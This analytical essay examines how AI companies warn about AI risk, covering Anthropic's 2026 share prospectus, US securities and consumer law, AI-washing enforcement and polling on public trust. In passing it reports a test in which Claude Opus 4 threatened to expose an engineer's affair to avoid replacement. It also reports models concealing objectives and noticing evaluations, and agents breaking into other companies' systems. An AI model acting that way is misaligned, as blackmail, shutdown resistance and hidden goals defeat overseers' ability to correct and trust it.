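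The survey shows that a researcher can fear extinction without having a model to sell. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", since that would require asking company employees the same questions. People who care about AI risk may have been more willing to respond. The question Alexander quotes also sets no deadline, whereas Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade. An academic who expects danger in the next century could give the same answer as an executive who expects it before 2030, even though only the executive's view makes this year's decisions urgent.

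The evidence that founders worried about AI before they started their companies is strong for Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a strategy discussion with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped they could be brought to cooperate. That was four years before Anthropic was founded and nine years before he asked the industry to slow down together. Altman and Musk had also given their first warnings before they founded OpenAI.

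This rules out the crudest version of the accusation, that the companies invented the danger to sell a product. But early views do not determine what someone will say later. Altman warned about AI in 2015 and wrote the reassuring "The Gentle Singularity" in 2025. If his early fear proved that his later warnings were free of commercial interest, it would prove the same of his later reassurances.

Sincere beliefs can also serve a company without anyone planning it. A person who thinks AI will be overwhelmingly powerful has a reason to fear it, a reason to build it first and an exciting story for investors. Such people are more likely to found AI companies and raise the money to keep them going, so the market can select for people who sincerely hold this belief.

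Alexander cites an episode from The New Yorker that shows mixed motives inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to prevent a dangerous race. He remembers Greg Brockman repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" A warning that starts with a frightened employee at such a company may reach the public through a colleague who is thinking about the next funding round.

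Alexander's argument that a plot would be foolish counts against a secret plan, and Anthropic's troubles with Washington show how badly such a plan could go. But Serazio's and Kayser-Bril's arguments don't require one. Self-interest can influence smaller choices, such as which danger to mention, when to announce it and what remedy to propose. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely fear a catastrophe, for example, but the government would have struggled to stop them under the draft law they proposed.

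Profiting from a warning doesn't make the danger less real. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from warnings about fire, and fires still happen. People can also believe a company's warning but reject its proposed response. Bengio shares much of Anthropic's fear, but his advice in a Transformer headline in October was "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

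## What companies tell investors and courts, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its draft bill for a few members of Congress. On October 26, 2026, ten days after the bill leaked, it published the *prospectus* for its share listing, a document that describes a business to people who might buy its shares. This audience was much larger and could sue over mistakes in the document. A false prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars, whereas an executive who exaggerates in an essay may lose some credibility.

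### What the law rewards

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on *Form S-1*. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which must include a section called *risk factors* that lists the *material* risks to the investment. Courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

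Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that readers needed. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, though its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully. Damages are based on how far the shares have fallen below what buyers paid, excluding any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause.

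Disclosing a risk in the prospectus protects the company because a buyer cannot easily claim that the company hid it. Specific warnings also protect optimistic forecasts, because under the *bespeaks caution* doctrine judges read a forecast together with the warnings that accompany it. Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public has to rely on the judges' doctrine.

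A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that wording, and a year later the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding whether such wording is misleading.

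These rules encourage companies to list too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss that shareholders could sue over. Leaving it out has an expected cost of up to $10 million, while a lawyer can write a paragraph about it in a few hours. A company would include the paragraph whether or not it believed in the danger, so the paragraph is weak evidence of what its executives believe.

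Before the filing, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with unusually few consequences, and that this would change in a document signed by its officers and directors. Mistaken reassurances and capability claims do carry more serious consequences in such a document, but warnings carry even less risk than before because the law rewards them.

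*Quiet-period* rules, which restrict what a company says during an offering, also encourage silence outside the prospectus. Anthropic cited them when it declined to comment for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages (about 28%) in Anthropic's filing, according to Mint. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, devoted about 38 of 277 pages (about 14%) to them, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

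Page counts are a poor measure of AI risk, since SpaceX also has to disclose the risks of launching rockets. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. SpaceX's and Anthropic's warnings differ more in content than in length. SpaceX wrote that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot, Grok, carried a heightened risk of explicit content and misinformation. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

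Anthropic's warning to investors about human extinction is broad enough to cover smaller disasters, after which shareholders could still sue. The company would have struggled to justify leaving it out, because Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nolan (2026) cites this figure in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic also warned that models could "resist shutdown" and show "behaviour resembling blackmail". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company was describing advanced future systems and did not say that Claude behaves this way now. But in May 2025 Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in a test set in an invented office, where Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. A shareholder's lawyer could compare Anthropic's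 "could" with Facebook's. Anthropic would presumably answer that a contrived test is not the harm it was warning about, and that it had published the result itself.

Anthropic was more direct about the limits of its safety tests. In a September draft that Reuters saw, quoted by Hindustan Times, it wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the public version, it wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These passages reveal more than the one about extinction because they describe a specific weakness in work that Anthropic uses to attract cautious customers, who can also read the prospectus.

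### The prospectus and the speeches

On three subjects, Anthropic's statements to investors can be set beside what its leaders and researchers told the public.

| Subject | To investors | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to humanity | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Checking models | Models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and alignment may become harder to measure | Hubinger: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
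| Speed | New models drive revenue, and frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (September draft) | Amodei: the whole industry should slow down |

The first row shows the largest difference. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The quoted wording supports the point about style, since Anthropic attributed the concerns to people "within our organization", other researchers and regulators, without adopting them as its own. Amodei had been less guarded in an essay on regulation, writing that by 2023 and 2024 it was "clear to Anthropic" that AI might one day misbehave in ways that could threaten humanity.

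Anthropic listed many dangers but described the worst one more mildly than its chief executive does. One likely reason is that Anthropic would need a basis it could defend in court for any probability it put in a prospectus. A sincere estimate is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but shareholders could still sue if Anthropic had left out facts that undermined the estimate.

Companies told investors and courts much the same thing about how hard it is to check models. According to The Information, Anthropic had already disclosed that references to being tested appeared more often in Mythos's output than in that of its predecessors.

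The statements about speed do not contradict each other either, because Amodei never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. But investors got a clearer account of how slowing down could hurt the company. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The waiting period Amodei proposed would slow that process. The draft was less informative about the cost of safety work, which it described as "resource-intensive" without giving a figure.

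The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, lost more than $600 billion in value on September 14 and 15, just after Amodei called for a slowdown. Within days, Amodei and Altman stressed that pacing would not mean investing less, and the index recovered. Enthusiasm for a new Meta product also contributed to the recovery.

Anthropic listed its own statements about AI's dangers as a risk because they "may be used against us in litigation", according to a passage quoted by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could use Amodei's essays to show that the company had foreseen the danger. Public warnings may therefore carry a legal risk that the same warnings in a prospectus do not, which makes the essays slightly better evidence of sincerity.

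Anthropic still found buyers when it listed its shares in November, and they do not seem to have minded the warnings. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, an existing investor, had played down the September version, saying "people are just reacting to a draft", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The price might have been higher without the 93 pages, but the sale suggests that those buyers either already knew about the dangers or treated the warnings as routine.

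### Harm to other people

A prospectus covers harm to the public only where it could become a cost to shareholders. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned *deskilling*, in which people lose abilities because a machine does the work. But The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" were not yet fully understood.

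Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose charter requires it to balance profit against a public purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms that would supply much of the statement's content, so he has a stake in the idea. Still, the law does leave the gap he describes, since a company could obey every disclosure rule without filling it.

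The same gap helps explain why the large companies Saeri and colleagues studied acknowledged so little AI risk. The sample was the 100 most valuable listed companies as of December 15, 2025, and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers searched each company's website early in 2026 and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model then classified passages about AI by type of risk, and people checked each result. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it described no response to it.

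Of the 100 largest companies, 68% acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimated the share among the largest 1,000 at 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 46%. For that estimate, each of 100 companies chosen at random from the other 900 represented nine companies, which implies that only about 35 of the 100 randomly chosen companies acknowledged any of the risks.

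| Sector | Average number of risks acknowledged, 100 largest companies | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and telecommunications | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Farming, mining, construction and other manufacturing | 0.6 | 0.4 |

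The table leaves out a small group of other service companies, only three of which were among the largest 100. Information companies still had the highest average, 4.8 risks, after Saeri and colleagues excluded the developers of general-purpose AI.

These low figures seem to conflict with the idea that companies warn too much. Many of the companies are not listed in the United States, which partly explains this. The study also counted dangers such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while US risk factors about AI mostly concern lawsuits and competitors. A mining company may therefore warn investors at length that rivals could use AI better and still score zero.

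Saeri and colleagues compared the companies' statements with the judgments of 272 AI risk experts and found no reliable relationship between how severe the experts judged a risk to be and how often companies acknowledged it (rank correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in a few hands or that AI systems might have interests of their own. Anthropic, which was not in the sample, raised both subjects in its prospectus, though it treated AI sentience as a commercial risk that might bring new regulation.

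Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and what they are doing about each. They cite research that found British companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with European peers after Britain made climate reporting compulsory. This is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because there is no agreed unit, like tons of emissions, for measuring the danger that a model will deceive its developer.

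### When companies exaggerate their AI

*AI washing* means overstating how much AI a product or business uses, or what that AI does. It is a type of capability claim, and US regulators have punished it under laws much older than the technology. The SEC acts against companies that deceive investors or investment clients, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against those that deceive customers.

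The SEC settled its first two cases in March 2024, both against investment advisers. In September the FTC announced a group of cases it called Operation AI Comply. The main cases through 2025 included these:

| Company | Regulator and date | The claim | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not built this ability | $225,000 penalty |
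| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | FTC, September 2024 | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Evolv | FTC, November 2024 | Its AI scanners would find weapons in schools and ignore harmless objects | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | No fine; some schools could cancel contracts |
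| accessiBe | FTC, January 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool did not do so | $1 million payment |
| Presto | SEC, January 2025 | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | No fine; had to notify customers |

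Founders have faced heavier consequences than companies. In June 2024 the SEC accused the founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. In April 2025 it brought a case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed its users' purchases. According to the government, contract workers completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also criminally charged both founders.

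None of the companies in the table builds frontier models, and most of the penalties would be trivial for one that does. The cases were relatively easy to prove because they concerned present facts, such as whether people were taking the orders. A forecast of AGI is much harder to punish. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong, though the speaker has to believe it and cannot leave out facts about its basis if the omission would mislead investors. Altman's statement that "we built AGI" was about the present, but a regulator would first have to establish what he meant by AGI, so the term's vagueness, which helps companies raise money, also protects them in court.

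In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described "Powerful AI" that can surpass top human experts in nearly all mental work and run for weeks with little supervision. It also argued that AI could change the economy more than electricity did. The prospectus's risk factors make such promises safer for the company if shareholders later complain, because they warn that the promised AI might never arrive or might escape control.

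### The states' case against OpenAI

What companies tell consumers is covered by different laws from what they tell investors. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

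OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The claim about protections is the same kind of reassurance as those in dispute. A court could check whether the protections exist and how often they fail, but "industry-leading" only compares OpenAI with its competitors, whose products might also be unsafe for children.

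State consumer laws differ, but most prohibit deceptive statements whether or not the company meant to deceive. A court has to decide what an ordinary user or parent would have understood OpenAI to be promising. Companies can usually defend vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, because no reasonable person relies on it. "We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery. A statement that a product blocks self-harm instructions for users under 18 would be a testable factual claim. "Safe" falls somewhere between the two. Any product with so many users will harm someone, so the court would have to decide how much safety the word implied.

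The court then has to compare that promise with how ChatGPT behaved at the time. A few terrible conversations would not prove a general claim false if the safeguards almost always worked. The states' case would be stronger if OpenAI's own tests had shown frequent failures that the company did not disclose. OpenAI's published safety documents could help either side, because they can show both that the company knew about a weakness and that it disclosed it.

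OpenAI's other warnings are unlikely to help it much, because a warning usually protects a company only against the danger it describes, and only if it reaches the people who need it. The statement about human extinction that Altman signed in 2023 gave parents no information about whether a 14-year-old should discuss depression with ChatGPT.

The eight states may be able to win penalties for deception without proving that a particular statement led to a particular death. Families suing OpenAI for compensation generally have to show that the company or its product caused their loss, which is difficult when a user was already ill or in distress. The states have also asked for an order halting tests of advanced models. To grant it, a judge would have to find that the danger comes from the models themselves as well as from what OpenAI said about them.

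## 2023 to 2026: What the messages did to public trust

Most Americans already distrusted the people who run AI companies when eight states accused OpenAI of misleading its users in October 2026. Two weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of adults had little or no trust in those leaders, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Because a great deal else happened in the same years, this distrust can't simply be blamed on the companies' warnings or reassurances.

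### Four measures of opinion

People can worry about AI, distrust the companies that build it, believe it may end humanity, or want stricter laws, but these attitudes do not always go together. For example, someone who trusts Anthropic may still want a law to restrain its rivals.

The most useful polls repeat a question in the same words. The Pew figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the Gallup figures from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Gallup (2025). The earlier Quinnipiac figures come from a trend document by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The table omits Gallup's results for 2024.

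| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned (Pew Research Center) | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | | | | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |
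| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | | | 21% | | 31% | 27% |

Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but that cannot explain a jump two years later. Among adults under 30, though, concern kept rising and reached 55% in 2026. Gallup's measure fell and then rose almost to where it started. Only Quinnipiac's shows a large recent increase, and it covers a single year.

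Other polls give higher or lower figures, partly because they give respondents different answers to choose from. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 57% of registered voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but a single result cannot show a trend. A July 2026 analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation even found that the share of voters who said AI made them feel worried had fallen over three years, to around four in ten.

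Gallup asks about trust in businesses that use AI, which include banks and shops as well as AI developers. Trust was higher in 2026 than in 2023, although it fell in the last year of that period. Among adults under 30, it dropped from 30% to 20% in that year.

Poll questions about AI companies have varied more. In 2023, 82% of voters did not trust the companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of adults worried the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The two figures come from different questions, so they don't show that trust improved.

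People can reasonably be very concerned about AI killing everyone even if they think the chance is only 2%. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll that month came closer to measuring how likely people thought extinction was. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

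Worry that AI will end the human race fell between April 2023 and late 2024, then rose again after March 2025. In April 2023, 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about it (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November and 36% in late 2024, according to YouGov and MarketingProfs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

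In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Voters wanted a slowdown before the industry called for one. Vox reported that in 2023, when Amodei still thought a pause made little sense, 72% of voters wanted slower development.

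Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has polled are less concerned about AI than Americans are. In Pew's 2025 international survey, 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of Americans. South Koreans could read about the same executives' warnings, so the warnings alone do not produce American levels of concern. But they may have had a larger effect in the United States, where the companies are based and get more coverage.

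### Why the trend cannot identify a cause

The jump in Pew's figures came as millions of people first tried ChatGPT and the heads of three leading laboratories signed a statement about extinction. Either could have caused it. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Many were therefore forming an opinion from a mix of product demonstrations, news stories and executives' remarks.

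Later years brought layoffs, lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, agents that broke into other companies' systems, and data centers. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. People can dislike higher electricity bills without hearing a warning from a company such as Anthropic. A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that 29% worried most about electricity costs and 21% about job losses.

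Fear for jobs is harder to separate from what executives say. According to Pew, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Respondents may have been reacting to layoffs, to Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work, or to both, since a layoff looks more ominous after an executive has predicted it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Public opinion can also change what companies say, as it did if they softened their message about jobs in spring 2026 because AI had become unpopular.

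Answers to YouGov's question about extinction seem to track the companies' messages more closely. Worry fell in 2024, as several company leaders turned to reassurance, and rose again later. But only liberals became more worried, even though conservatives could hear the same executives. Party politics probably influenced how people took the warnings, especially after the Trump administration sided with developers who wanted lighter rules.

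The warnings of September 2026 allow a sharper comparison because they were intense and came within a few weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended eight days after Amodei's essay, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August, but with about 1,277 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life was also about the same as in March. So the most widely reported warnings yet had no clear immediate effect on general attitudes, though neither question was about extinction, where an effect would be most likely.

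### An experiment that could separate speaker from message

Researchers could write one warning, for example that AI agents may escape human control within ten years, and randomly assign readers to see it attributed to the head of an AI company, an independent scientist or a government official. A fourth group would read something unrelated. All four groups would answer the same questions about concern, trust, extinction and regulation right after reading and again a month later, to show whether any effect had lasted.

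Comparing the company group with the fourth group would measure the effect of a company's warning, and comparing it with the scientist group would measure how much it matters that the speaker sells AI. Readers might discount the executive's warning as advertising, or find it more convincing because it seems to go against the company's interest. A further version could tell half the readers what the company stood to lose by giving the warning, to test whether people respond to costly signals as the theory predicts.

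Such a study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, when a share *p* of people would agree anyway, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

If half of the readers would agree anyway, researchers need about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 in all, to detect a five-point difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their experiments on headlines. But they varied which dangers or benefits people read about, and the New York University experiment varied how humanlike the wording was, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the speaker.

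### Distrust and support for slowing AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust relates to the laws people want. In a survey from May to July 2023, 1,099 US adults rated statements about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. The analysis allowed for age, income, politics and several other differences between respondents.

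People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. Support was 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) lower for each standard deviation of extra trust in companies, and 0.23 higher for each standard deviation of extra trust in government. When Bullock and colleagues also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the association with trust in companies shrank to 0.14, and trust in companies was no longer associated with support for bans. Perceived danger was more strongly associated with support than any kind of trust. For each standard deviation of perceived danger, support was 0.49 standard deviations higher for slowing AI and 0.59 higher for bans.

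This correlation comes from a single point in time, so it cannot show that distrust makes people want a slowdown. People who already want one may come to distrust the companies that resist it. The measure of trust also overlaps with the measure of danger, because one of the three trust questions was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, and someone who answers no is describing a risk as much as a lack of trust.

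If the associations were causal, a company that warned the public would increase support for a slowdown by making AI seem more dangerous, but would also reduce that support by appearing honest and gaining trust.

### Ninety minutes or less at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how hearing the case for extinction risk at length affects people's views. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

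About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest kept theirs the same.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them, which is too few to establish a pattern.

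The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates before it began were already far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The study had no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. The results suggest that a sustained argument can shift the views of some interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. They provide no evidence about company warnings, because Soares was not selling an AI model.

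### Jobs and children, or extinction

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that warning of extinction is a poor way to campaign for stricter AI rules, because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

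Opposition to data centers and a voter survey support the argument that the public is worried about concrete harms from AI. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that within one week in spring 2026, Maine advanced a statewide ban on data centers and Missouri voters removed half a city council over a $6 billion project. In 2025, opponents and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth more than $150 billion. Voters surveyed by the Foundation for American Innovation also tended to worry more about economic disruption than about a loss of human control.

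But a message test measures what people say they would do, and the message that fills a town meeting may not be the best one for passing a law on frontier models. A campaign about electricity bills could end with cheaper electricity and no safety testing. Campaigners can also warn about more than one danger, since Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms.

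The finding complicates the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to protect themselves. If extinction is the danger least likely to move people to act, a company can mention it fairly safely. Amodei's forecast about jobs was much riskier for Anthropic, because people are more likely to act on a threat to jobs.

### The advice to stop frightening customers

Marketing writers have mostly told AI companies to talk about something other than risk. Rob Walker argues in Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* that successful technology brands "led with wonder, not worry", and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by warning that it might destroy attention spans. Paul Argenti, a Dartmouth professor who studies corporate reputation, told Axios that the first AI company to understand the power of communication would win.

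Gioino (2026) develops this argument furthest in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make people think of a crash. Gioino argues that even a promise of safety reminds customers that there is something to fear, so Amodei's constant talk about safety would fix the danger in people's minds and make the whole AI industry look unsafe.

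Amodei disagreed in an August 2026 post on X, attributing the public's negative view to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases, rather than to executives' comments about risk. That can only be part of the explanation, because many people already expect medical benefits. In 2024, 44% told Pew that AI would have a positive impact on medical care, and 19% expected a negative one. Many people also distrust the companies' motives. In a May 2026 poll (CBS News, 2026), 71% thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace workers.

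Walker also overlooks how little fear there is in AI advertising. The commercials Serazio studied were about book clubs and fan letters, much as Walker would recommend. The warnings come mostly in essays, interviews and testimony.

A warning could still damage the industry while helping the company that gives it. Gioino notes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. If warnings make all AI seem dangerous but Anthropic seem careful, its rivals share the damage without the benefit, which would make Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" understandable even if every warning was true. To check this, pollsters would have to measure trust in each company separately before and after a warning.

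Airlines could leave danger out of their advertisements partly because government inspectors and crash investigators were watching for it. If an AI company stopped talking about danger, it would leave a larger gap in what the public knows about the risks, because outside evaluators still work largely on terms the company has agreed to.

Gioino's own example of Pan Am also shows that promising safety can leave a company worse off than saying nothing. In the 1980s the airline advertised its security while hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A federal jury later found that Pan Am had committed willful misconduct in its security.

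Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company would lose three points of public trust by admitting a danger now, and 20 points if it hid the danger and was found out. Hiding it loses less trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. For AI developers the chance is probably higher, because their employees resign and talk to reporters, evaluators work in their offices, and their agents leave traces on other people's computers, as OpenAI's did on the German website.

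Years of general warnings that AI might be catastrophic would not excuse a developer for concealing a particular break-in or failed test, and might make the concealment look worse. Walker, too, writes that companies should not hide the dangers of their products. A developer could follow most of the marketing advice by keeping predictions of doom out of product launches, while still reporting incidents promptly and in detail. It would lose some of the attention that a frightening launch attracts, but its customers would learn about dangers from specific facts that outsiders can check.
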